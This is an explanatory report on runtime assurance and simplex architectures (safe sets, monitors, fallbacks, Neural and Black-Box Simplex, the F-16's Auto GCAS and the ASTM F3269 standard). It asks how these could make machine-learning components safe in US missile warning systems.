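# Runtime assurance and simplex architectures for machine learning in missile warning systems

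## What does a missile warning system do, and where does machine learning enter it?

A missile warning system is the network of satellites, radars, computers and staffed command centres that a country uses to detect missile launches and work out whether the missiles are heading towards it. The United States and Russia built theirs during the Cold War, and China now has early warning radars and infrared satellites too. A report from such a system can leave a president a few minutes to decide on nuclear retaliation, so a false alarm or a missed launch could be catastrophic. The US military wants machine learning to help its operators handle a growing volume of sensor data. A learned component, usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from training data instead of rules written by an engineer, and the ordinary methods of verifying software do not work on it. Aerospace engineers use a technique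 called runtime assurance to work with such components despite this. Whether the technique can be carried over from flight to missile warning depends on what a warning system does.

Much of what the public knows about American procedure comes from one document, Strategic Instruction 534-16, issued in September 2011 by US Strategic Command, which is in charge of US nuclear forces. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained a redacted copy in 2018 under the Freedom of Information Act. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026), a close reading by the institute's director, cautions that a newer instruction may have replaced this one and that much of the equipment has probably changed, but argues that the basic architecture still holds.

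### One launch, from plume to president

A ballistic missile's engines burn for the first few minutes of flight and give off a great deal of heat. Infrared satellites in high orbits detect that heat, usually before any other sensor detects the missile. In 2011, the Defense Support Program satellites and their successor, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), did this work. The first Defense Support Program satellite launched in 1970, and the Space Force moved the last two into a graveyard orbit in September 2026 (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*).

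The satellites send their data through relay stations, one of them near Menwith Hill in England, to a control station at Buckley in Colorado, where software combines the data into event reports and operators release them. This part of the chain is changing fastest. The Space Force is replacing the ground software with a system named FORGE, partly because the old system alone cannot process the amount of data that operators now receive, according to one of its managers in Sodders's *Sense, Make Sense, Win*.

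If the missile is heading for North America, it climbs into the view of ground-based radars some minutes later. In 2011, Strategic Command listed early warning radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and England, plus an older radar for characterising attacks. Combat Forces Command, the Space Force's operating arm, has since accepted the Long Range Discrimination Radar at Clear in Alaska. A radar sends out radio waves and times the echo, so it gives the object's position and speed directly. A computer can use these to work out where the object will land.

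Reports from both kinds of sensor go to the Missile Warning Center and to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches North American airspace. NORAD's missile and space staff compare the reports and make a recommendation, and NORAD's commander then assesses whether North America is under attack. Regional commanders report on attacks on US forces and allies in their areas. Strategic Command makes the assessment if the responsible command cannot. The assessments go to the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Canadian government, among others.

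This chain only produces information about the world. It does not steer a vehicle or fire a weapon, so runtime assurance, which engineers developed for control systems, is an awkward fit.

### False alarms and misses

Strategic Command splits the job into three roles, in a passage quoted by Hayes. *Detection* means identifying a "mission event", such as a missile launch or a nuclear detonation, against a background of aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. *Discrimination* means analysing the event's characteristics, such as its location and direction, to tell whether it threatens US interests. *Notification* means transmitting the result to command centres, by computer or by voice, with the who, what, when and where needed for a decision. Detection and discrimination are separate because the system should detect any rocket launch, including a foreign satellite launch, and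 then determine whether it is a threat. Strategic Command counts a missile as a threat if it could endanger North America, the waters within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, or US forces, national security interests or allies.

A missile warning system can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a warning when there is no attack, and a miss is an attack that produces no warning. Strategic Command writes that each role involves a tradeoff between performance and the rate of anomalous reports, that staff can adjust this tradeoff, and that the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated".

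The reason is statistical. Suppose software scores every patch of heat for how much it resembles a missile and reports anything above a set threshold. Real missiles tend to score high and sunlit clouds tend to score low, but the two groups overlap, because a dim missile can score below a bright reflection. Raising the threshold removes some reflections but also loses some missiles, and lowering it does the reverse. With the same data and scoring method, an operator can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Reducing both requires a better sensor or a better scoring method, and machine learning is meant to provide the latter.

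Where to set the threshold is a policy choice, and the United States chooses differently for strategic and theater warning. Strategic warning, which concerns a nuclear attack on the country, has to be "timely, accurate, continuous, unambiguous". Theater warning serves forces in a region who may be under fire from short-range missiles. For them, Strategic Command accepts "the increased likelihood of false event reports" in exchange for speed, a doctrine called "assured" warning. This makes sense for troops who need to reach a shelter, because a false alarm briefly disrupts their work, while a missed launch may kill them. The terms used in theater procedures reflect this difference. An operator who reports a launch that did not happen has made a "false report" and sends a cancellation, while an operator who fails to report a real one has committed a "mission failure".

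Theater and strategic warning use the same satellites and control station. Hayes worries that a fault in this shared equipment could affect both, and that a regional error might now travel upward faster than it did in the looser command system of the 1980s. He also objects to the word "unambiguous", arguing that real information usually arrives degraded and that a procedure that assumes otherwise is "likely often misleading if not delusional". His criticism of the wording seems fair, but designers can still infer from the word that a component with a tolerable error rate for theater use may be unacceptable for strategic use.

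### Dual phenomenology

The main American protection against false alarms is dual phenomenology, which means confirming a missile attack with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, normally infrared satellites and radar. For example, a glint of sunlight can cause a false detection in an infrared sensor but returns no radar echo, and a fault in a radar's computer produces no heat for the satellites to detect.

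Requiring two types of sensor to agree, known as dual phenomenology, greatly reduces false alarms but increases missed attacks. Suppose that each type has a one in a thousand chance of reporting a nonexistent attack over some period, and misses one real attack in a hundred. (These numbers are illustrative; the real ones are secret.) If the errors are independent, both types will report a nonexistent attack together only one time in a million, but at least one will miss a real attack nearly two times in a hundred. The rule therefore cuts false alarms by a factor of a thousand and nearly doubles misses. This benefit depends on independence, and anything that can cause false reports from both sensors at once, such as an error in shared software, removes it. Two satellites viewing the same plume from different angles, which Strategic Command calls stereo coverage, locate a missile better but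 do not count as dual phenomenology, since both detect heat.

Public accounts differ on where in the chain the rule applies. According to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, the US system issues an alert only after two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Richter and Tom's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* instead describes the rule as a condition for launching a retaliatory strike. In the passages that Hayes quotes, Strategic Command treats dual phenomenology mainly as a capability to be measured, and rates a sensor system "green" if it covers at least 75 per cent of a threat area. A system can therefore be rated green and still leave a sizeable gap that only one kind of sensor covers. Where the rule applies matters to anyone adding a new component, because requiring confirmation before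 an alert withholds information from leaders, while requiring it only before retaliation lets them see an unconfirmed report and wait.

### Machine learning as of late 2026

The publicly documented equipment in service is automated, but no public source confirms that the live strategic warning chain includes a learned component. When a squadron at Buckley accepted FORGE's new data-processing software in September 2025, Space Operations Command advertised its speed, accuracy and automation and did not mention machine learning. That squadron mostly handles theater warning and technical intelligence. The Space Force planned for FORGE to support the squadron responsible for the main strategic mission by early 2027. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes existing warning systems as semi-automated, with people interpreting the incoming information. Saltini and colleagues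 think it "highly likely" that cutting-edge AI is already being integrated into nuclear command systems, but they infer this from Strategic Command's stated priorities and from AI companies' partnerships with the nuclear weapons laboratories, and they acknowledge that much of the subject is classified.

The closest thing to a learned component in the chain is False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, a filter for SBIRS data. A track is a series of detections that might be one moving object. In *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, a Space Force article from autumn 2023, Sodders reports that personnel were following more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. Those figures imply about five real events a month, but Hayes cites six to twenty missiles in a single quiet shift at Buckley.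 Perhaps the two counts define an event differently. The ratio is best read as a sign that false tracks vastly outnumber real ones.

The filter uses dozens of features of each track, including motion, speed and altitude, to separate real tracks from false ones. In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 tracks, it cut false tracks by 80 per cent without discarding any real events. Northrop Grumman, the contractor that develops the filter, gives a figure of 70 per cent on its *Ground Systems* page. An 80 per cent cut would help operators considerably, but at the quoted ratio it would still leave 240 false tracks for each real one.

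The finding that no events were lost is harder to judge, because Sodders does not say how many real events were in the test. If real events were as common in the test as in operations, there were only about 83. A filter that loses none of 83 could still have a true miss rate as high as 3.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the team added thousands of real launches from the archive, the result is far stronger. Neither version of the test would show how the filter handles a missile unlike any in the archive. John Stengel, a Northrop director, told the defence technology outlet C4ISRNET in January 2024 that when countries modify their weapons or build new ones, his team has to add them to the training scenarios.

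It is also unclear what the filter does with a track it rejects. Sodders writes of reducing the false events presented to operators, which suggests that the filter hides rejected tracks, while Stengel described software that marks a track as doubtful but still shows it to the operator. If the filter hides a real event by mistake, the operator has no chance to catch the error. If it only marks the event as doubtful, the operator can still correct the error, but the filter saves less work. The Space Force planned to accept the filter for operations by early 2025. Public confirmation that it did so is hard to find, so for now the software is best described as developed and tested.

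In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, asked companies for a system that would go further, a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". According to the solicitation, as quoted in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026), the software should combine radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports, and issue "confidence-scored alerts" within five seconds of receiving the data, preferably within two. The alerts should support workflows in which an analyst takes part, workflows in which a person only supervises, and fully automated ones. Peck links the project to space threats and missile defence and does not say it would be part of the nuclear warning chain. Still, the solicitation asks for one learned system that turns all these sources into a single scored judgement.

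Chinese researchers have published work on the same idea for recognising ballistic missiles. Richter and Tom cite studies by researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army, some of which use AI-assisted models to merge a missile's characteristics from several sensors into one output. Merging reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor and lets the system keep working if it loses another. Richter and Tom object that a merged output can make it hard to trace a detection back to its source. An officer who sees "missile, 97 per cent" cannot tell whether infrared and radar each detected it or whether one high-confidence input outweighed another that detected nothing. Under time pressure, the officer may accept the number in place of two separate confirmations.

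Richter and Tom conclude that China probably lacks a dual phenomenology safeguard. The evidence is thin, because journal articles show what interests researchers, and Richter and Tom themselves say that Chinese practice is difficult to assess with high confidence. The engineering point does not depend on their conclusion, and it applies to American plans too. FORGE's managers want to take in ground radar data and correlate satellite and radar detections in the same system. That system can still keep the satellite and radar assessments separate, but someone has to design the software to preserve them.

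Runtime assurance would let a learned component of this kind handle the difficult sorting and scoring without anyone having to prove it correct. A software monitor, simple enough to verify, runs beside the component and checks the sensor data and the component's output for signs that the system is about to break a safety limit. When the monitor finds one, it rejects the output and a fallback takes over. The fallback is a simple, verified function that engineers trust to keep the system safe.

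## How does a simplex architecture keep an untrusted component safe?

Engineers often protect a computer system against faults by running several copies and having them vote on the output. This guards against a burnt-out circuit board but not a software bug, because every copy has the same bugs. One remedy is to have separate teams write different versions of the program. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Lui Sha (2001) questioned the common belief that such diversity makes software robust. Sha argued for backing up a complex program with a simple one, which is the idea behind the simplex architecture.

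### Sha's case for a simple backup

The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides based on Sha's own, begins with three postulates. Complexity breeds bugs: other things being equal, a more complex program is harder to make reliable. Bugs are not all equal: a team fixes the obvious ones quickly, but the last few are much harder to find. And budgets are finite, so effort that goes into one version is not available for another. A formula puts these together:

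R = exp(−kCt/E)

R is the probability that a program runs for a time t without failing, C is its complexity, E is the effort spent on it, and k is a constant. The failure rate, kC/E, doubles if the program becomes twice as complex and halves if the team puts in twice the effort.

If kt = 1, a program with C = 10 and E = 10 has a reliability of exp(−1), or 0.37. If three versions split the same effort equally, the reliability r of each falls to exp(−3), or 0.05. A majority vote gives the right answer if at least two versions work, and the probability of that is 3r² − 2r³, or about 0.007. If the team instead spends half the effort on a simple core with C = 1, which does only what safety requires, the core's reliability is exp(−1/5), or 0.82. The complex program gets the other half of the effort, and its reliability falls from 0.37 to 0.14, but its failures no longer endanger anyone as long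 as the core can take over.

These numbers make voting look worse than it is. With kt = 0.01 instead of 1, one version has a reliability of 0.990, three versions sharing the effort reach 0.997, and the simple core reaches 0.998. Under this model, three versions beat one whenever the single version would fail less than about 4.5 per cent of the time, and designers of safety-critical software normally aim for a far lower failure rate. Voting therefore makes unreliable software worse and reliable software better in this model, while a simple core does well in both cases.

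The model also leaves out the switch. If the switch is as complex as the core and shares the core's half of the effort, their combined complexity is C = 2, and the figure of 0.82 drops to 0.67. The formula treats every failure as permanent, although a program that mishandles one input may handle the next correctly. The voting calculation assumes that versions fail independently, but *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on a later form of the design, warns that redundant computing remains vulnerable to correlated faults and design faults, which are common in learned components. For example, two neural networks trained on the same data may well misread the same image.

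Engineers in other fields still rely on diversity. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on using AI agents in mission-critical engineering, operating experience with digital controls in the nuclear field points to software faults shared by identical copies as the main cause of simultaneous failures. The paper describes design diversity as the established defence. Sha's proposal is also a kind of diversity, because the core is deliberately unlike the program it backs up.

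The slides illustrate the idea with a student, Joe, who must write a sorting program. A fast, correct program earns an A, a slow, correct one earns a B, and an incorrect one fails. Joe can write bubble sort, which is slow, without mistakes, but has only a 50 per cent chance of getting the faster quicksort right. His best plan is to write both. The program runs quicksort, checks the result, and runs bubble sort on the original list if the result is wrong. Joe then gets at least a B and has an even chance of an A. The plan depends on a quick and reliable check, which is possible for sorting because the program can check the order in a single pass and, with a little more work, check whether any items are missing.

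### The switch and the safe set

Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe the simplex architecture in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. They wanted factories and armed forces to be able to upgrade software without shutting systems down, and they first developed the design for feedback control and radar systems. Voting between redundant computers didn't help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade one of three computers, the other two outvote it and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new software has a bug, the whole system fails. Sha and colleagues therefore allowed redundant components to give different outputs as long as each met the same safety requirements, as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep an airline passenger alive.

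In a simplex design, the monitor switches between two controllers, here the learned component and the fallback. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which applies the design to deep learning, notes that engineers have to work out the switching rule separately for each system.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two sets of states to define precisely when the switch should act. A state is a list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as a car's position and speed. The *constraint set* contains every state that breaks no safety rule at that moment. If the rule is that two aircraft must stay at least 30 metres apart, the set includes states in which they are far enough apart now but closing too fast to turn away in time. The *safe set* is the part of the constraint set that the system,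 once inside, never leaves while the fallback is in control.

The safe set therefore depends on the fallback as well as on the machine. A car whose fallback brakes hard has a larger safe set than the same car with a fallback that brakes gently. The fallback also limits the learned component, since the monitor has to keep the machine inside the region that engineers have certified for the fallback. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) identify this as a main weakness of the simplex design, because a cautious estimate of the certified region restricts the learned component more than safety requires.

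In the simplest version that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the system repeats four steps many times a second:

1. Sensors measure the current state.
2. The learned component proposes an action.
3. The monitor calculates the state that this action would lead to by the next step.
4. If that state is in the safe set, the monitor lets the action through. If not, the monitor discards it and the fallback acts instead.

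A system that starts in the safe set never leaves it, because at each step the monitor either allows an action that leads to another state in the safe set or hands control to the fallback, which by definition keeps the system there. The system therefore never breaks a safety rule. This proof doesn't depend on how the learned component behaves, so engineers can retrain or replace the component without proving anything again.

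### A car and a wall

Suppose a car is driving straight at a wall, and its fallback is full braking, which slows it by 8 metres per second every second. The safety rule is that the car must not hit the wall, so the constraint set contains every state in which it has not hit the wall. A car with speed v and braking deceleration a needs v²/2a to stop, which is 25 metres at 20 metres per second and about 56 metres at 30. At 40 metres from the wall, the car is therefore in the safe set at 20 metres per second but not at 30, although it is in the constraint set at both speeds.

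Now suppose a learned component is driving the car. At 20 metres per second and 28 metres from the wall, it proposes to accelerate at 3 metres per second squared. The monitor checks ten times a second. After one step of acceleration, the car would be 25.99 metres from the wall at 20.3 metres per second and would need 25.76 metres to stop, so the monitor allows it. After another step, the car would be 23.94 metres from the wall and would need 26.52 metres to stop, so the monitor rejects the proposal and the fallback applies the brakes. The car stops 23 centimetres from the wall.

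If the monitor had allowed that second step, the car would have hit the wall at more than 6 metres per second, even with full braking from then on. The switch has to act before the limit is reached because a moving car has momentum. A monitor that acted only once the rule was broken would act at the moment of the crash. In practice engineers add a buffer, because without one the car in this example would stop only 23 centimetres from the wall.

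The safe set for a car fits in one formula, but for more complex machines it can be very hard to calculate, and the methods that work often produce a set much smaller than the true one. The monitor can instead simulate, while the machine is running, what would happen if the fallback took over after the proposed action. It allows the action only if the simulated machine reaches a known safe condition without breaking a rule on the way. This avoids calculating the whole set in advance, but it requires more computing during operation, and long predictions are more sensitive to errors.

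### What the guarantee assumes

The proof applies to the engineers' mathematical model of the system. It holds for the real machine only if the model is correct, the measurements of the state are accurate, there is enough time to act, and the fallback is itself safe. The machine must also start in the safe set. For example, a monitor cannot prevent a crash if it first takes charge of a car when the car is 40 metres from a wall and heading towards it at 30 metres per second.

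Suppose the road is wet and the brakes are only half as effective as the model assumes. The monitor makes the same calculation and brakes at the same point, but the car now needs more than 51 metres to stop and hits the wall at about 14 metres per second. The proof fails because it assumes the fallback will keep the car in the safe set, and the engineers calculated that set for a dry road. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out that a physical failure can likewise change how a system responds, and the original simplex design may then stop working.

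Engineers can protect against this by planning for a range of conditions and counting a state as safe only if the fallback would succeed in all of them. At 20 metres per second, a monitor designed for wet roads would make the car brake 50 metres from the wall instead of 25 metres, even on a dry day. This reduces performance, and the guarantee covers only the range of conditions that the engineers chose, so it would not hold on ice.

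False measurements cause a different failure. If the distance sensor reads 5 metres too high, the monitor brakes 5 metres too late and the car hits the wall at almost 9 metres per second. The model, the brakes and the software all work correctly, but the monitor has checked the wrong state. If engineers know that the error never exceeds 5 metres, they can subtract 5 metres from every reading. They cannot correct the readings this way if they don't know how large the error can be, or if an adversary chooses it.

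Hobbs and colleagues recommend additional checks for sensor data that have stopped arriving or that fall outside a reasonable range. A false but plausible reading would still pass these checks. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that leaves a pedestrian out of its description of a street. Every later step of reasoning can then be formally correct but still rely on that incomplete description.

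In *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, Crenshaw (2008) traced collisions among small laboratory cars to flaws in the camera system that located them. She redesigned the system so that it also reported its confidence in each location, and the cars stopped when their locations were uncertain. In her trials, the redesigned system reported cars correctly at least 99 per cent of the time. Stopping was a good response because a stationary toy car is safe almost anywhere. The method also depends on the confidence being accurate, because the cars would not stop if the system were confident in a wrong location.

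The assumption about measurements goes back to the first simplex report, in which Sha and colleagues assumed that the states of the controlled system are "observable and controllable". A missile warning system fits this assumption poorly because it has incomplete data and controls nothing.

The third assumption is that the monitor has enough time to calculate and the machine has enough time to respond. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to engage, the car travels another 6 metres and hits the wall at nearly 10 metres per second. The proof assumes the fallback takes effect immediately, so engineers must include every delay in the model or in the buffer.

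The fallback must also work, and it must end in a safe state. A car can stop, an aeroplane can fly in a holding circle, and a spacecraft can enter an orbit that keeps it clear of others. The F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision avoidance system rolls the wings level and pulls up. But a fallback that is safe by one rule can be dangerous by another. For example, full braking keeps a car from hitting a wall but may cause a lorry to hit it from behind. Hobbs and colleagues use the term *innocuity* for the requirement that an override cause no unacceptable harm elsewhere. The formal guarantee covers only the rules that someone included.

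The monitor also needs verification, and it adds parts that can fail and places an attacker can strike. Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance if a simple controller could do the whole job or if engineers can verify the complex one exhaustively. They also say that runtime assurance should add to, not replace, the confidence engineers already have in the main controller. This is sensible, because a system that relies on its fallback every few seconds gets little benefit from the learned component.

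### Filters that adjust an action

A basic simplex switch offers only two choices, the proposed action or the fallback's. In the car, this means normal driving until the last moment and then full braking. A filter instead makes the smallest change to the proposed action that keeps the system safe. Hobbs and colleagues describe a family of filters called active set invariance filters. These filters use a function h that measures the safety margin and is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the action closest to the proposed one for which h does not shrink too fast. The permitted rate of shrinking falls to zero as the margin does, so the system can approach the edge but not cross it.

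For the car, let h be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. The filter limits the rate at which h shrinks, per second, to the current value of h. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and the learned component proposes to accelerate at 3 metres per second squared. At 50 metres from the wall, the filter reduces the acceleration to 2, and at 45 metres it allows none. At 35 metres it brakes at 4, and at 25 metres at the full 8. A passenger would prefer this to the switch, though the filter intervenes much earlier.

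Sources disagree on whether filters also prevent chatter, which is rapid back-and-forth between commands. Hobbs and colleagues associate chatter with switching and credit filters with smooth output, while Jäger and colleagues list chattering as a drawback of safety filters. They may have different implementations in mind. A clearer disadvantage is that a filter must solve an optimisation problem at every step, which takes more computing than a switch and gives engineers more to verify. A filter also needs a range of actions between the proposed one and the safe one, which is available for braking but not for some other decisions.

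### Neural Simplex

In the traditional design, the fallback stays in control forever once it takes over, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* by Phan, Grosu and colleagues. This keeps the machine safe, but it may never finish its job. Neural Simplex adds a rule for handing control back to the neural network and a way to retrain the network after a mistake.

Phan and colleagues require more than a return inside the switching boundary before the network regains control. Otherwise, the network might immediately repeat its mistake, and control would keep switching between it and the backup controller. In one version, the monitor simulates the network in control for a number of steps and hands over only if it would not have to intervene. In another, it waits until the state is a set distance inside the boundary. The choice affects performance but not safety, as long as the monitor never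 hands back control in a state where it would immediately have to take it away.

While the fallback is in control, the network runs in "shadow mode", in which it keeps proposing actions but the machine does not carry them out. A simulation works out what each proposal would have done. The training software heavily penalizes proposals that would have taken the machine out of the safe set, and rewards safe ones according to how well they perform.

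In a simulation of balancing a pendulum upright, Phan and colleagues found that networks penalized for unsafe proposals during training learned to avoid them. They trained networks in two ways, using two learning algorithms. In the first, they replaced each unsafe action a network proposed with the fallback's action and trained only on the replacement. In the second, they trained on the unsafe proposal itself, with a penalty. They then tested every network from the same 1,000 random starting positions without correcting its actions. The networks trained on replacements made an unsafe proposal in all 1,000 tests, after about 15 steps on average, while those trained with penalties made none in 500 steps.

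The exact numbers may not carry over to other systems, because a pendulum is a simple one. But the likely reason for the difference is general: a network doesn't learn to avoid unsafe proposals if its training never includes their consequences. A monitor can therefore keep a machine safe during training while the trained component remains dangerous without the monitor.

Retraining also requires a way to determine what would have happened. For a pendulum or a rover, engineers can calculate this from the laws of motion. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers can access the system's full state, and they acknowledge that reconstructing it from partial information is error-prone.

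### Black-Box Simplex

The traditional design needs a fallback that engineers have proved safe in advance, and for many complex machines nobody knows how to build one. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by checking each plan while the machine is running. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by computers.)

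The learned component proposes one action. A second controller, which can also be unverified, builds a plan that starts with this action and is meant to end somewhere safe. For the car, the plan might be to accelerate for a tenth of a second and then brake to a stop. The monitor simulates the whole plan, allowing for disturbances such as wind. If the plan is safe throughout and the machine can repeat the plan's last command forever without breaking a rule, the monitor stores the plan and the machine carries out its first action. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the machine carries out the next action of the last stored plan.

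Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe if it starts with one safe plan and the monitor accepts only safe ones. The monitor replaces a stored plan only with another that has passed the check, so there is always a safe plan to follow, however badly the two controllers perform. They point out that a monitor that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem, so they prove a second result, which they call transparency. It states that the learned component is always in control if it proposes only actions from which recovery is possible, the second controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

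In one simulated test of Black-Box Simplex, neural networks steered 15 F-16 aircraft across a circle towards each other. Two aircraft collided when the networks alone were in control. With Black-Box Simplex, all 15 crossed while staying at least 1,500 feet apart, in a pattern that resembled a roundabout. The pattern emerged from the monitor's repeated rejection of unsafe plans, although nobody had programmed it.

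Black-Box Simplex needs a more complicated monitor than the traditional design, in which the monitor may only have to check a number against a boundary that engineers worked out in advance. Its monitor has to predict the motion of the whole system, including every possible effect of the disturbances, many times a second. This moves some of the verification work from the fallback to the monitor and gives up some of the simplicity that Sha argued for.

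Jäger and colleagues use several verified fallbacks for mobile robots rather than one. Their system builds the safe region during operation to suit current conditions, and switches between fallbacks to give the learned component more freedom. In their tests, the robot remained safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

Black-Box Simplex still needs an accurate model and measurements. The monitor starts every simulation from the measured state, so if the sensors are wrong, it can approve a plan that is unsafe from the machine's actual state.

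## What do aerospace practice and standards demand of the monitor?

The clearest example of runtime assurance in service is the F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. It overrides a human pilot, rather than a learned component, to prevent crashes in which the pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground, usually after passing out, becoming disoriented or concentrating too hard on something else. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, US Air Force statistics attribute 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Earlier systems only warned the pilot. They were prone to false alarms, and an unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, as Lyons, Ho and colleagues point out in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015).

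### The F-16's ground-collision system

Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow during a recovery, adds a buffer, and compares the result with a terrain profile built from elevation data stored on board. Recovery starts the instant the two touch, as Thuloweit explains in *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor*. The autopilot rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about 5 g, or five times normal gravity, until the aircraft is clear of the ground, and then returns control to the pilot. The monitor is therefore checking whether the fallback can still save the aircraft. This version of simplex simulates the fallback in flight instead of calculating the whole safe set beforehand.

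On 5 May 2016 a foreign student pilot training in Arizona lost consciousness in a turn of almost 9 g. His F-16 dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, radioed him three times to recover, and an automatic voice warning to pull up sounded in the cockpit. By the time he regained consciousness and pulled on the stick, Auto GCAS had begun its recovery manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

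In NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division announces that Israel will install the system and says it has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Lockheed Martin gives the same totals on a web page that dates partly from about 2019, so they may be out of date. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 F-16s. Counting saves also involves judgement. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents involving the F-22, which has a different version of the system. Lockheed Martin regards only one as a definite save, while the Air Force Safety Center counts all three. Despite the uncertain count, the US Navy will begin installing the system on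 Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

### Keeping needless activations rare

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among their aims, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues consider this order critical to the system's acceptance. Pilots can switch the system off, and one told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so, which would leave them with no protection.

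The designers therefore needed to know when a recovery is too early. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and then rated the timing and their own anxiety. From the results, engineers derived a "nuisance budget" of 1.5 seconds, meaning that pilots do not mind a recovery that starts no more than that long before the last moment when the aircraft could still clear the ground. Earlier efforts had measured the margin in height, but Lyons and colleagues found that the time limit is the same for all aircraft, because the aggressive manoeuvre already reflects what each aircraft can do.

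This gives the monitor a narrow window. The student's F-16 was losing more than 900 feet a second on average, so 1.5 seconds of that dive covers roughly 1,350 feet. Errors in the aircraft's position, the terrain data and the timing have to fit inside that margin. Pilots who want to fly very low can choose a mode with smaller buffers and accept less protection.

Auto GCAS also stays inactive in some situations, including landing, aerial refuelling and flight too slow for the manoeuvre. It does nothing if a subsystem it depends on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit might otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Doing nothing is a reasonable response to bad data when a trained pilot is flying, but much less reasonable when the monitor is there because nobody trusts the component in control.

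The Air Force's Air Combat Command reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights without a failure. This record suggests, at 95 per cent confidence, that the true failure rate per recovery is below 0.2 per cent in the conditions tested. The designers also estimated that the system would have prevented 98 per cent of past crashes. That is an excellent result for a backup to a trained pilot, but civil certification of an untrusted component can require far higher reliability.

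### The parts that ASTM F3269 names

ASTM International first published the standard F3269 in 2017 to bound the flight behaviour of drones. The second edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), appears to be the latest, and its title no longer mentions flight or drones. ASTM still wrote it mainly for drones, but says it may also suit crewed aircraft and aviation ground systems. In the paper *ASTM F3269*, working group members Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues suggest using the design on software that combines data from several sensors. Such software is much closer to missile warning than flight control is, but the standard's worked examples all concern aircraft.

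The standard divides a system into five parts:

| ASTM's name | Role | Must engineers assure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Complex Function | Produces the normal output; here, the learned component | No |
| Input Manager | Checks incoming data before the other assured parts use them | Yes |
| Safety Monitor | Decides which part should supply the output | Yes |
| RTA Switch | Passes on the output that the monitor selected | Yes |
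| Recovery Function | Keeps the system within its limits; here, the fallback | Yes |

A part is "assured" when there is enough evidence that engineers developed it with acceptable rigour. ASTM uses Auto GCAS as an example and lists the pilot in the first row. Pilots are licensed, but a licence does not cover every way a person can fail.

The monitor can check the learned component's output, the behaviour of the whole system, or both. In a cargo drone project at the German Aerospace Center, the monitor checks the whole system's behaviour, specifically whether the drone has left its permitted area. If it has, the fallback ends the flight before the drone can reach a populated area. The fallback is allowed to sacrifice the drone because the design protects people on the ground. Designers therefore have to decide early which system they are keeping safe. ASTM calls this the "Larger System" and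 leaves designers to define it.

A designer can also use several monitors with different methods. ASTM then requires an arbitrator to resolve conflicts between them, since the switch must have exactly one source of output at all times. The single-source requirement suits a rudder, which can follow only one command, but it suits a command centre less well, because a command centre can display two conflicting assessments side by side.

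### Boundaries and coverage

ASTM asks designers to set two boundaries. The outer one marks the limits of acceptable behaviour, and crossing it means the runtime assurance system has failed. The inner one is the trigger threshold, where the monitor hands control to the fallback. The gap between them must allow time to detect the problem, choose a fallback, switch to it and recover. Designers must measure every delay from sensor input to the end of recovery. Both boundaries may move during operation, but ASTM cautions that moving boundaries can be imprecise and may need an extra margin.

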